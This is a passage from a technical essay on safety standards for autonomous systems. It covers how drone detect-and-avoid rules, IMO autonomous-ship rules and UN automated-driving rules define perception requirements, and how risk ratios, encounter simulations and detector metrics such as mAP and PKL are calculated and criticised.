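The fourth row is odd because the drone would have to yield to an aircraft that is landing at a small country airfield without broadcasting its position, but the detection provision would not require the drone to be able to detect that aircraft. AOPA points out that many of the busiest airports for private flying lie outside Class B and C airspace.

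In the last row, the proposal shifts part of the burden from the drone's perception to the crewed aircraft's equipment, rather than requiring sensors to match a human lookout. A pilot can regain priority by carrying a transmitter. FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* accordingly describes drones that automatically avoid "other cooperating aircraft". The FAA considered the simpler option of requiring every crewed aircraft below 500 feet to broadcast, but decided against it because of the cost.

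When the FAA reopened the consultation in January 2026, it acknowledged that more than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed the right-of-way plan. Groups representing firefighting, crop-spraying and medical pilots, balloonists and parachutists joined AOPA in opposing the plan. The National Agricultural Aviation Association wrote in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft".

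AOPA has two main arguments. The first is that right of way has traditionally favoured the less manoeuvrable aircraft, and a drone that can stop and hover is usually the more agile. The second is that pilots can't avoid what they can't see. AOPA cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study in which the modelled chance of spotting a small drone was far below 50%, and well under 10% for the kinds hobbyists fly. The Mississippi pilots were poor at spotting even a much larger drone. A cockpit receiver wouldn't necessarily help, because the FAA generally bars or limits ADS-B transmissions from certain drones, partly for fear that large numbers of them would saturate the frequencies.

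Transmitters have limits as well. AOPA counts at least 17,000 crewed aircraft in the United States that have no electrical system and so can't carry standard ADS-B equipment. Portable battery-powered devices would suit many of them, and AOPA wants the FAA to approve these quickly. But the proposed devices would transmit only to nearby aircraft, not to ground stations, so a drone would need an onboard receiver, and AOPA found no explicit requirement for one. AOPA also reads the FAA's explanatory text as giving drones close to structures priority even over aircraft that are broadcasting. It would accept a few exceptions to its own position, such as for a highly visible drone hovering during an inspection.

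Drone operators disagree among themselves. AVweb's *Industry Groups Weigh In on FAA BVLOS Rulemaking* reports that Wing, a drone delivery company, opposed requirements to detect aircraft that aren't transmitting, even in Class B and C airspace and the densest areas. Wing called the requirements "not supported by evidence" and warned that they would add weight, cost and complexity. Amazon's drone division argued for several layers of protection because even properly installed transmitters will sometimes fail. Amazon's argument is closer to the pilots' position than to Wing's.

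Wing has some reason to worry about weight, because a heavier drone does more damage when it falls. But if a drone without the sensor has no other way to detect the glider, and the glider's pilot can't see the drone, safety depends on the two rarely being in the same place. AOPA disputes the assumption that few aircraft fly below 500 feet, and even if few do, a low chance of meeting does not remove the duty to avoid a collision, as Underhill and colleagues noted. On perception, the pilots have the stronger argument, because the proposal would often make the party less able to avoid a collision responsible for doing so.

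The law set 7 December 2026 as the deadline for the final rule, which the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing since 10 July, according to AVweb. The FAA had not published it by 6 December, so the provisions on who has priority could still change.

### Autonomous ships

The IMO has taken nearly the opposite approach to priority. It adopted the MASS Code in May 2026 "on the understanding" that an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships. The Code is voluntary, applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a mandatory version should follow by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032.

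The Code combines two meanings of equivalence. Its basic test for approving a ship is a level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", which is a standard of outcome. But under the navigation chapter, the ship should also comply with the collision regulations, including Rule 5, which requires a lookout by sight and hearing. A shipowner could in principle meet the safety standard without complying with Rule 5, like the owner of the ship without microphones.

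That chapter calls for "adequate situational awareness" instead of a lookout. IMO defines this awareness as perceiving the surroundings and the state of the ship's systems, understanding what they mean and predicting what will happen next. The navigation system should continuously monitor "all information necessary for safe navigation", analyse the situation, predict how it will develop, and make its information and analysis accessible.

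The chapter doesn't specify which information is necessary. It sets no requirement to hear a horn, read a light or understand a radio call, and no range at which the ship should detect anything. Suppose a fishing skipper radios that he has nets out and can't turn. A human officer would take this into account, but a navigation system that can't understand speech would miss it, even with excellent radar. The wording about situational awareness doesn't settle whether that information was necessary.

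What counts as replacing a human lookout depends on the ship's operational envelope, a description of its capabilities and limits. The applicant drafts this and agrees the criteria for approval with the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. One flag state could insist on microphones and a person listening to the radio, while another accepted radar and cameras. The IMO intended the Code to be neutral about technology, with good reason, since a list of sensors written in 2026 would soon be out of date. But the Code could have named the tasks and stayed neutral. For example, a requirement to "detect a fog signal at a stated distance and estimate its direction" can be tested without prescribing a particular device.

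Until someone writes such requirements, Rule 5 is the strongest basis for insisting that a ship be able to hear. An examiner can ask how the ship complies with it. Whether microphones and software count as hearing remains open to interpretation.

The Code also requires one master to be responsible for the ship at any given time, either on board or in a control centre ashore, and it allows remote operators to keep the watch. Sensors may therefore serve a human lookout instead of replacing one. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which someone bears responsibility without the information, time or means to exercise it. Such a gap could easily arise in perception, because a master ashore can see only what the cameras transmit and hear only what the microphones pick up, if the ship has any.

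The IMO plans a period of practical experience before it writes the mandatory version. Leite Neves da Luz argues that the evidence from this period should include near misses and failed attempts to intervene, not just a count of voyages without casualties. The same reasoning applies to lookout, because a year of uneventful crossings would reveal little about how well a ship detects sound signals if no one sounded a horn near it in fog.

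### The careful driver

Road regulators have gone furthest in describing an idealised human. The automated driving regulations that the United Nations adopted in June 2026 use a "competent and careful" human driver as their benchmark. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, since some drivers are drunk or texting. But it contains no number, so two engineers could disagree about whether such a driver would have stopped in time.

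UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule, shows how to supply the number. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads while the driver attends to something else. Its guidance includes a simple model of a competent and careful driver, which testers can use to decide which collisions the system should have prevented.

When another car cuts in from the next lane, the model driver notices the danger once the centre of that car has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

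Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and the car cutting in is travelling at 40. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver starts to brake, by 2.9 metres while the braking builds up, and by 0.7 metres before the speeds match. The model driver needs a gap of about 10 metres when it notices the other car cutting in. If the car cuts in 12 metres ahead, the model driver avoids it, so the automated system must too. If it cuts in 8 metres ahead, the model driver hits it, so the collision is classed as unpreventable under the guidance.

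This standard is far more usable than "as good as a human". Anyone can repeat the calculation, and a manufacturer can't make the test easier by recruiting inattentive drivers. It also limits how long perception can take. The model driver takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, so if a system with the same brakes needs half a second to act on a confirmed detection, it has 0.65 seconds to confirm that the other car is moving over.

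The numbers are still a choice, and lengthening the 0.75 seconds to a full second would raise the required gap to about 11.4 metres and excuse more collisions. The model driver also never overlooks the other car, even in bright sun or heavy rain. This is an advantage in a benchmark, because the machine gets no allowance for human inattention. But the model doesn't measure how often a real driver would miss the car, so nobody can use it to show that an automated system is safer than the drivers it replaces.

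The model's precision also depends on its narrow scope. It covers only cars that cut in, cars that move out of the lane to reveal something slower ahead, and cars that brake. In each case, a measurable movement marks the start of the danger. There is no such marker for a pedestrian waiting at a kerb, because a competent driver may slow down in response to a glance or a turned shoulder, before the person starts to cross. To extend the method to city streets, regulators would have to decide which of these cues a careful driver should notice, and how soon.

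## Measuring avoidance: well clear, near collisions and the risk ratio

Road regulators can judge a system one encounter at a time, because the model driver either avoids the car cutting in or hits it. Aviation engineers score a drone over thousands or millions of simulated encounters and compare the result with what would have happened if the drone had done nothing. To do this, they had to set a distance for "well clear", choose an event to count instead of collisions, and agree on which encounters to simulate.

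### How close is too close

*Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (F3442, 2023), from the standards organisation ASTM International, applies to drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots, in airspace where they should seldom meet crewed aircraft. The drone loses well clear when another aircraft is both within 2,000 feet horizontally and within 250 feet vertically. The boundary is therefore a cylinder centred on the drone, 4,000 feet wide and 500 feet tall.

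A much smaller cylinder defines the near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Engineers count near collisions instead of actual ones partly because a simulator can then treat each aircraft as a point and ignore the shape of its wings. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than one in ten near collisions is an actual collision.

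Larger drones that fly under air traffic control have their own standard, DO-365, written by RTCA, a US body that sets standards for aircraft electronics. In *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022) simulated drones that meet DO-365 and listed the volumes they used.

| Situation | Horizontal distance (feet) | Vertical distance (feet) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
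| Small drone, well clear | 2,000 | 250 | – |
| Larger drone, well clear of cooperative traffic en route | about 4,000 | 450 | 35 |
| Larger drone, well clear of non-cooperative traffic | 2,200 | 450 | – |
| Larger drone, well clear near an airport | 1,500 | 450 | – |
| Near mid-air collision | 500 | 100 | – |

The 35-second threshold makes the boundary grow with closing speed. Two aircraft on a collision course with a closing speed of 200 knots lose well clear when they are about two nautical miles apart.

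These distances are compromises between safety and what equipment can do. A smaller volume is easier to protect with a short-range sensor, and ASTM acknowledges that its 2,000-foot boundary lets less capable equipment achieve a similar result. It justifies the choice by citing the lower closing speeds and the drone's small size. The margin is still thin. In the earlier example, where a drone and a light aircraft close head-on at 75 metres per second, the drone loses well clear eight seconds before impact and enters the near-collision cylinder six seconds later.

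### The ratio and its two parts

The main score is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(near collision, with the system) / P(near collision, without the system)

Both probabilities refer to the same set of encounters. A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every near collision, 1 means it makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means it makes near collisions more likely. Replacing "near collision" with "loss of well clear" gives the loss-of-well-clear ratio. ASTM limits both ratios, because a drone that always avoided other aircraft at the last moment could have a low risk ratio while repeatedly alarming their pilots.

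Underhill and colleagues split the risk ratio into two parts. The unresolved part counts near collisions that would have happened without the system and that it failed to prevent. The induced part counts those the system caused.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 encounters would end in a near collision if the drone did nothing. With its avoidance system on, the drone avoids 75 of these, leaving 25. But in five of the other 900 encounters, it causes a near collision by turning into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely. The unresolved part is 25/100, or 0.25, and the induced part is 5/100, or 0.05, so the risk ratio is their sum, 0.30.

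Another system might leave only 10 near collisions unresolved but cause 20 new ones. It would also score 0.30, though its faults are different. Unresolved cases usually come from a missed or late detection. Induced cases are more likely to come from a wrong estimate of where the intruder is going, or from an intruder that turns just after the drone does. Underhill and colleagues expect a few induced cases in any system, but treat a large number as a sign that the avoidance logic is creating a hazard. ASTM's limit applies to the total, so it does not distinguish between the two systems.

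### From radar tracks to a ratio

Engineers estimate these probabilities in simulation because measuring them in flight would require thousands of near collisions. They begin with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close together. Katz and colleagues describe models built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Researchers searched the tracks for encounters, extracted variables such as speed, altitude and climb rate, and fitted a joint probability distribution to them. The distribution has to be joint because the variables are related. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew speed and altitude separately would produce unrealistic traffic.

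To generate an encounter, the model draws a starting state for each aircraft and then works out, step by step, how its course, speed and height change. It draws the two paths independently if both aircraft fly visually without a controller, but together if a controller is involved, since an instruction to one pilot often depends on what the other is doing. Underhill and colleagues used 220-second encounters in which the aircraft start at least 3.5 nautical miles apart and are closest after 180 seconds.

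Engineers then simulate each encounter with and without the avoidance system. With the system, Serres and colleagues pass the intruder's true path through a sensor model that adds errors, and then through the tracking and alerting software. A simulated remote pilot picks a manoeuvre after a realistic delay, and a flight model carries it out. The team ran at least a million encounters for each scenario.

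The last step is to weight the results. Most randomly drawn encounters are harmless, so engineers draw more of the dangerous ones and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose 1% of encounters in the model would end in a near collision, but these make up half of the 10,000 that engineers simulate. Each of those 5,000 counts as 0.02 of an encounter (1% divided by 50%), and each of the 5,000 harmless ones counts as 1.98 (99% divided by 50%).

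If the system fails to resolve 1,000 of the dangerous encounters and turns five of the harmless ones into near collisions, the weighted counts are 20 and 9.9, for a total of 29.9. The weighted count without the system is 100, so the risk ratio is 0.30. Omitting the weights would give an incorrect ratio of 1,005/5,000, or 0.20. The five induced near collisions account for a third of the remaining risk because each represents many ordinary encounters. If the engineers had simulated only encounters heading for a near collision, the induced part would have been zero by construction.

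A simulation also includes only the perception errors someone has put into it. The airborne radar in the simulations by Serres and colleagues has random errors of 70 feet in distance and one degree in direction, plus smaller constant offsets. At three nautical miles, a one-degree error shifts the intruder's measured position by about 320 feet. But the model assumes that the radar tracks every aircraft within its range and field of view. A good risk ratio from such a simulation therefore shows that the drone can avoid traffic if its radar works as specified, but it is not evidence that the radar will detect a glider against a hillside.

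### TCAS and ACAS X

The method has long been used for airliners. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which spread through airline fleets from the mid-1990s, tells pilots to climb or descend when it predicts a collision. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about 8-fold if one of the two aircraft has it (a risk ratio of 0.125), and about 62-fold if both have it and their pilots follow its instructions (0.016). The second ratio is almost exactly the square of the first, as one would expect if each aircraft had an independent chance of preventing the collision. In practice, the two systems also coordinate by radio so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends.

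The condition that pilots follow the instructions is not always met. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted the one from TCAS.

TCAS relies on hand-written rules, which became hard to adjust as traffic grew. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best manoeuvre in a large table that an optimisation program computed in advance. The developers spent 15 months alternating between simulations and adjustments. They also flew 279 scripted encounters, far too few to estimate a risk ratio, and used them to check and correct the simulator. These flights exposed several performance problems, and a further nine months of ordinary flying showed that parts of the alerting and tracking software still needed changes.

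This is a strong precedent for accepting simulated ratios, but it has a large limitation. TCAS finds other aircraft by interrogating their transponders, so the 8-fold reduction does not apply to aircraft without one. The same method can be used to assess a drone that must detect these aircraft with a camera, but the confidence airlines have gained in TCAS's sensor does not extend to the camera.

### The limits for small drones

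The 2023 version of F3442 sets different limits depending on what the crewed aircraft carries.

| Crewed aircraft | Highest permitted risk ratio | Highest permitted loss-of-well-clear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts its position by ADS-B | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Has only a transponder, or is non-cooperative | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A drone can therefore meet the standard while failing to avoid nearly a third of the near collisions and half of the losses of well clear that it would otherwise have with silent aircraft. Both risk-ratio limits are looser than the 0.125 estimated for a single aircraft with TCAS.

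The limits assume a working system. They include normal delays, sensor errors and blind spots, but ASTM deals with breakdowns separately. In low-risk airspace, the system must lose its function less than once per 100 flight hours and give dangerously misleading information less than once per 1,000. In medium-risk airspace, both rates must be ten times lower. Leaving breakdowns out of the ratio makes little difference if they are this rare. A system that scored 0.30 when working and was out of action for 1% of its flying time would have an overall ratio of about 0.307.

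ASTM revised its *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* in May 2025. Its scope now defines "infrequent" encounters with crewed aircraft as no more than one every four days on average. The revision also introduces a measure for collisions between two drones but leaves the limits to future work. The measure follows DO-396, RTCA's standard for the small-drone version of ACAS X, which uses a smaller near-collision volume because two parcel drones 400 feet apart are in little danger of touching.

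ASTM's companion *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (F3705, 2025) explains how to show compliance. As in the ACAS X programme, applicants fly enough tests to show that their models of the sensor, the software and the aircraft are accurate, then obtain the ratios mainly from simulation. The guide does not cover monitoring after the drone enters service.

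The limits may change. ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), a project that began in July 2025, will review the risk ratios against recent research, including the Mississippi trials and the simulations by Underhill and colleagues. It will also address the different stand-ins for a collision that operators use in their incident logs. Until operators agree on one, a regulator cannot directly compare their counts of close calls.

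### Is 0.30 as safe as two pilots?

When two crewed aircraft meet, both pilots can see and avoid each other. The pilot of a crewed aircraft may never see a small drone, so F3442 assumes that only the drone will act, which means the drone's system has to replace the efforts of two pilots.

Underhill and colleagues tested whether 0.30 is strict enough by simulating pairs of pilots with the visual search model described earlier. The pairs' risk ratios ranged from 0.004 to 0.24, depending on visibility and how well the pilots searched. On near collisions alone, a drone that only just meets the standard performs worse than every simulated pair.

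Underhill and colleagues multiply each risk ratio by the probability that a near collision is an actual collision. Earlier research put this probability at 0.025 for two crewed aircraft and between 0.0006 and 0.001 for a drone and a crewed aircraft. The probability is lower for the drone because it is small, and this offsets its higher risk ratio.

| Pair | Risk ratio | Chance that a near collision is a collision | Product |
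|---|---|---|---|
| Two crewed aircraft | 0.004 to 0.24 | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.006 |
| Crewed aircraft and compliant drone | 0.30 | 0.0006 to 0.001 | 0.00018 to 0.0003 |
| Crewed aircraft and drone with no avoidance system | 1 | 0.0006 to 0.001 | 0.0006 to 0.001 |

The compliant drone's range lies inside the range for human pairs. The drone is about two to three times as dangerous as the best pair and at least twenty times safer than the worst. Underhill and colleagues nevertheless conclude that drones meeting the standard will be at least as safe as two crewed aircraft, because their simulation overstates how well pilots avoid collisions. Once a simulated pilot has seen the other aircraft, a NASA algorithm with perfect knowledge of its position and speed chooses the manoeuvre. Their argument is fair, because real pilots would have to prevent about 99% of near collisions to beat the drone,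 which is hard to believe when they fail to see half of the aircraft that pass them.

But the last row of the table extends their calculation to a drone that detects nothing, and that drone also falls inside the human range. The comparison therefore depends little on perception. If matching the collision risk of two pilots were enough, many small drones might need no sensors.

They do need them because of the duty to yield, which a drone can breach even when the two aircraft are unlikely to touch. The loss-of-well-clear ratio comes closer to measuring such breaches, and it is not discounted for a drone's small size. The discount also shrinks as drones get larger. F3442 allows drones up to 25 feet across, while the research behind the multiplier gave priority to wingspans of up to 13.7 feet.

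Researchers on the second Mississippi project also simulated pairs of pilots, using the lower search effectiveness (β) from their own flights. The results in ASSURE's *A65* (2024) are much worse for the pilots. The table gives ratios for two Cessna 172s when both pilots try to avoid each other.

| β | Turn rate | Delay between seeing and turning (seconds) | Risk ratio | Loss-of-well-clear ratio |
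|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,859 | Standard | 12 | 0.584 | 0.650 |
| 2,859 | Three times standard | 6 | 0.297 | 0.481 |
| 4,081 | Standard | 6 | 0.309 | 0.529 |
| 17,000 | Standard | 12 | 0.122 | 0.244 |

ASSURE concludes that these simulations support the limits of 0.30 and 0.50, citing the second and third rows, which come close to both. But these rows use favourable assumptions. Pilots need about twelve seconds to react and turn, not six, and ASSURE itself calls a turn at three times the standard rate excessive for normal flying. In the first row, which uses the recommended β and a realistic delay, two pilots still have more than half the near collisions they would have had without looking. A drone at the 0.30 limit would have about half as many near collisions as these pilots, even before any allowance for its size. With the older β of 17,000, the pilots would have clearly fewer than the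 drone.

So 0.30 falls somewhere in a wide range of estimates of human performance and is not itself a measurement of it. Whether it is stricter or looser than the performance of two pilots depends mostly on how well one thinks pilots search.

ASSURE's simulations also support the assumption that the drone alone must avoid the collision. When only the Cessna's pilot tried to avoid the 18-foot drone, the risk ratio was 0.93 with a 12-second delay, so the pilot prevented about 7% of near collisions.

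These figures are less precise than their three decimal places suggest. ASSURE attributes them to a set of 10,000 encounters, but the published risk ratios move in steps of 1/320. That fits its smaller set of 100 encounters, each repeated ten times, of which 32 would have ended in a near collision. Some results can also only be explained as noise. With a β of 2,592 and only one Cessna avoiding, increasing the delay from nine to twelve seconds appears to lower the risk ratio from 0.763 to 0.688.

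### What one number leaves out

A risk ratio is relative, so it does not measure how often near collisions will happen. If a drone without an avoidance system would have a near collision every 1,000 flight hours over a busy valley, a system with a risk ratio of 0.30 reduces that to one every 3,300 hours. Over a remote forest, where the drone would have one every 100,000 hours without the system, the same ratio gives one every 330,000. A regulator also needs the encounter rate to work out the actual risk.

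Where encounters are extremely rare, ASTM calls the ratio uninformative because its denominator would be near zero, and accepts that a regulator may not require a detect-and-avoid system. That explanation is not quite right, because the ratio is calculated on the assumption that an encounter has occurred, and an encounter over northern Canada can be as dangerous as one anywhere else. The practical difficulty is that nobody has enough data to model such encounters realistically. The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the duty to avoid other aircraft, which does not depend on how many there are.

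The ratio is also an average, so it can hide poor performance in one condition, as an average miss rate can. Suppose one in five potential near collisions involves an aircraft below the horizon. A camera system that scored 0.15 against aircraft seen above the horizon and 0.90 against those below it would average 0.30 and pass. ASTM partly guards against this by requiring the company that assembles the system to document any environmental conditions in which the system misses the limits, which means the company has to calculate separate ratios.

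Finally, the risk ratio depends on the encounter model and the simulation's other assumptions. ASSURE found a risk ratio of 0.413 for two Cessnas making standard turns, with a β of 4,081 and a nine-second delay. Underhill and colleagues used a similar β of 4,250 and a ten-second delay, and found no risk ratio above 0.24. The two groups used different encounters, turning rules and assumptions about visibility, and the published results do not show how much each contributed to the difference.

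Even in a large official study, choosing the encounters can involve some improvisation. Serres and colleagues wanted a million encounters with a particular mix of speeds, altitudes and climb rates for each type of larger drone. For traffic under air traffic control, the model did not produce enough of some combinations, even from ten million draws, so they filled about 40% of each set with other encounters chosen at random. MITRE, the research organisation preparing the safety assessment, reviewed and accepted the resulting mix. For small drones, ASTM requires encounters that represent the airspace where the drone will fly, to the satisfaction of the aviation authority. Makers have more freedom in choosing encounters than in any other part of the calculation, and an authority that checks only the final ratio does not review that choice.

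## From a collision target to a perception requirement

A limit on the risk ratio applies to the whole system, so designers have to work backwards from it to find how far a camera must see. The earlier drone scored exactly 0.30, with 0.25 from unresolved near collisions and 0.05 from induced ones. If its manoeuvres succeed in 95% of the cases where it has a reliable track in time, it needs such a track in at least 79% of cases (0.75 divided by 0.95) to keep the unresolved part at 0.25. How early it needs the track depends on how fast the two aircraft approach each other and how long the drone takes to respond.

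### The time budget

A drone flying at 50 knots towards a light aircraft flying at 100 knots might need three seconds to confirm a track, two to decide and 20 to manoeuvre.

detection range = closing speed × (time to confirm + time to decide + time to manoeuvre)

At 150 knots, 25 seconds comes to 1.04 nautical miles, or 1.9 kilometres. A camera with 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view has about 67 pixels per degree. At that distance, an 11-metre wingspan covers a third of a degree, or about 22 pixels, and a fuselage 1.5 metres deep covers only three pixels vertically.

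Whether 20 seconds is enough for the manoeuvre depends on the target. If both aircraft start at the same height, the drone can stay well clear by getting 250 feet above or below the other before they are 2,000 feet apart. That leaves 12 of the 20 seconds, so it must climb or descend at 6.3 metres per second. To avoid only a near collision, it needs 100 feet of vertical separation in 18 seconds, or 1.7 metres per second. A drone that climbs slowly or waits for a remote pilot needs a sensor with a longer range. The airliner system TCAS allows five seconds for the pilot to respond, according to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, and five more seconds here would add nearly 400 metres to the required range.

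The same calculation gives very different results on the road and at sea. The times for the car and the ship in this table are illustrative, and all three columns are calculated for the same camera.

| | Drone meeting a light aircraft | Car approaching a pedestrian | Ship approaching a fishing boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 150 knots | 50 km/h | 20 knots |
| Confirm | 3 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1 minute |
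| Decide | 2 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Manoeuvre | 20 seconds | 2 seconds of braking | 9 minutes |
| Detection range | 1.9 km | 28 m | 7.4 km |
| Width of target | 11 m | 0.5 m | 10 m |
| Width in the image | 22 pixels | 69 pixels | 5 pixels |

(The car slows to a stop while braking, so it covers only half the distance it would at full speed.)

The pedestrian is easy to see, but the car has one second to recognise the danger and decide what to do. The ship has 12 minutes, but the boat appears tiny at first and is hard to see.

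### Why the requirements trade against one another

The head-on case needs the longest range, but it does little to determine the required field of view. If the light aircraft crosses the drone's path at a right angle, on a collision course, it appears 63 degrees to the side of the drone's nose. A forward camera with a 60-degree view would miss it, because the camera covers only 30 degrees to each side. Faster aircraft can also approach from behind. Covering the full circle at the same sharpness takes six cameras. Spreading one camera's 4,000 pixels around the circle would leave fewer than four pixels across the wingspan.

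More images take longer to process. Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, extended the AirTrack detector to several cameras and ran it with two cameras at eight frames per second on a drone's onboard computer. They flew it against intruders at closing speeds of up to 144 kilometres per hour, about half the 150 knots in the example. At 150 knots and eight frames per second, the aircraft get nearly 10 metres closer between frames.

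Reducing false alarms also reduces range, because software usually waits for several detections before it confirms a track. At eight frames per second, a detector that finds an aircraft in 80% of frames takes an average of 0.6 seconds to make three detections in a row and 1.3 seconds to make five. Farther away, where it finds the aircraft in only half the frames, three in a row take an average of 1.75 seconds and five take 7.75. At that distance, requiring five detections instead of three delays confirmation by six seconds, which reduces range by about 460 metres.

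In return, the stricter rule reduces false alarms. If clutter triggers a false detection in one frame out of 100, independently each time, three in a row will occur about once in a million tries and five about once in ten billion. The benefit is smaller in practice because real false detections are not independent. A bird, for example, stays in view from one frame to the next. Track continuity also matters, because software that drops a track after one missed frame has to start the wait again.

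Position errors also reduce the time available to avoid a collision. Kapoor and colleagues found that their estimates of distance were noisier than those of direction, which a camera measures directly. If a system overestimates a distance of 1.9 kilometres by 20%, it will overestimate the time remaining by five seconds. TCAS withholds its advice to climb or descend when an intruder's track is highly uncertain, so a poor position estimate can have the same result as a missed detection.

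### Searching for safe combinations

Because the properties of a perception system trade off against each other, setting a separate minimum for each would rule out some safe designs, such as one with a narrow view but a long range. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) instead search for every combination of properties that keeps the risk below a target. Their simulator takes a description of the perception system, simulates the whole aircraft in an encounter, and outputs whether a near collision occurred.

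They describe a camera-based detector with three numbers. One is its horizontal field of view, and the other two define a line along which the chance of detection falls with distance:

detection probability = y₀ × (1 − r / x₀)

Here r is the distance to the intruder, y₀ is the detection probability at zero distance, and x₀ is the distance at which the line reaches zero. With y₀ at 1 and x₀ at 2,000 metres, the detector finds an aircraft 75% of the time at 500 metres and 50% at 1,000. The model counts no detections beyond 1,000 metres. To keep the model cautious, its lines were set at or below the performance of two real neural networks. In 200 simulated encounters, using these lines led to more near collisions than using the networks.

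The simplest search tries everything. With 21 values of x₀, 21 of y₀ and eight fields of view, there are 3,528 combinations, and 10,000 encounters for each makes 35 million simulations. The safe set contains the combinations in which fewer than 30% of encounters end in a near collision. (This threshold is an illustration. It is a probability per simulated encounter, so it isn't the same as a risk ratio of 0.30.)

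The faster method, smoothing bandits, is named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. Each combination is a machine, and each simulation is one pull of its lever. The program concentrates on combinations that look safe or that it has hardly tried. It also uses results from similar combinations, but gives them less weight where the risk changes steeply. It accepts a combination once the risk is below the threshold with 95% confidence. On a simpler problem, balancing a pendulum, it found most of the safe set after 500 simulations, compared with 4.4 million for the full grid. After 2,000, it had also wrongly accepted two unsafe combinations. An authority could guard against such errors with little extra computation by running the full 10,000 encounters for the one combination that a maker proposes to use.

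The resulting requirement is much easier to test than "avoid collisions", because a tester can measure detection probability at each distance. But it is valid only for the avoidance logic and encounters in the simulation. The three numbers also omit latency, position error, false alarms and whether misses occur singly or in long runs. A detector that misses every other frame and one that misses every frame for ten seconds and then works for ten could both have a 50% detection rate, though the second is far more dangerous. Adding three more properties with ten values each would make the grid 1,000 times larger, so search efficiency matters.

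### Accurate on a dataset, or fit for avoidance

Developers usually score detectors on labelled recordings instead of in encounters, and the most common score is average precision. A detector gives each object it reports a confidence level. The scorer counts only the reports above a confidence threshold, lowers the threshold step by step, and calculates at each step what share of the reports are correct and what share of the real objects the detector has found. Average precision combines these shares into one number for one class of object, such as cars, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that number over the classes.

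Average precision gives every object in a class the same weight. If a detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians, its recall is 98% whether those 20 were standing on distant pavements or stepping in front of the car. When scores are averaged across equally common classes, a distant parked car also counts as much as a child in the road. *EPSM* (2025), which proposes a safety metric for object and lane detection, criticises average precision for ignoring the type and speed of objects.

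One remedy is to give more weight to the errors that matter for avoidance. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) proposes a metric that penalises missed objects in zones where a collision is possible and accounts for how late a detection comes. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues, 2025) proposes two adjusted scores. The latency-aware score compares each detection with the object's position when processing finishes. The planning-aware score ignores hidden objects and rejects any detection that places an object's nearest surface more than half a metre too far away, because a car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle will brake late.

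The three scores each put a different detector first, even on the same graphics card:

| Detector | Sensors | mAP | Latency-aware score | Planning-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 56.3 | 46.7 | **36.9** |
| TransFusion-L | Lidar | 64.3 | **53.6** | 27.0 |
| BEVFusion | Camera and lidar | **68.4** | 49.2 | 26.0 |

BEVFusion is the most accurate of the three detectors but takes 119 milliseconds per frame, while the other two take 80. With faster software on the same card, its time falls to 20 milliseconds and it also has the best latency-aware score. So a perception requirement has to cover the computer as well as the detector.

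Tanaka and colleagues also tested whether the direction of an error affects driving. They gave a simulated car perfect detections, then shifted every detection within 20 metres by 0.6 metres, either towards the car or away from it. mAP was almost the same whether objects were shifted closer (83.2) or farther away (83.3). The driving score was 0.928 with perfect detections, 0.935 with objects shifted closer and 0.858 with objects shifted farther away. The planning-aware score fell to 76.6 for the closer shift and 24.7 for the farther one, so it penalised the dangerous error more heavily. But it also fell to 25.0 when objects beyond 20 metres were shifted farther away, which hardly affected the driving score (0.925), so it exaggerates the harm from distant errors.

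A second approach is to ask what the vehicle would do differently because of an error. Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, run a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. Each run gives a probability for each place the car might be over the next few seconds. Their metric, PKL, adds up the differences between the two:

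PKL = Σ over future times of Σ over positions of p(true) × ln( p(true) / p(detected) )

Suppose a planner considers one future moment and has only two options, stopping or driving on. Given the true objects, it stops with probability 0.9. If the detector misses a child in the road and that probability falls to 0.1, PKL is 1.76. If the detector misses a distant parked car and the probability falls only to 0.88, PKL is 0.002. Perfect detection gives a PKL of zero.

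PKL inherits the planner's faults. If the planner would have driven on even with the child in its list of objects, PKL does not penalize missing the child. It can also overlook an error that makes a path much riskier without changing the planner's choice. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) therefore compares the costs that the planner assigns to its options, and reports catching serious errors that PKL misses.

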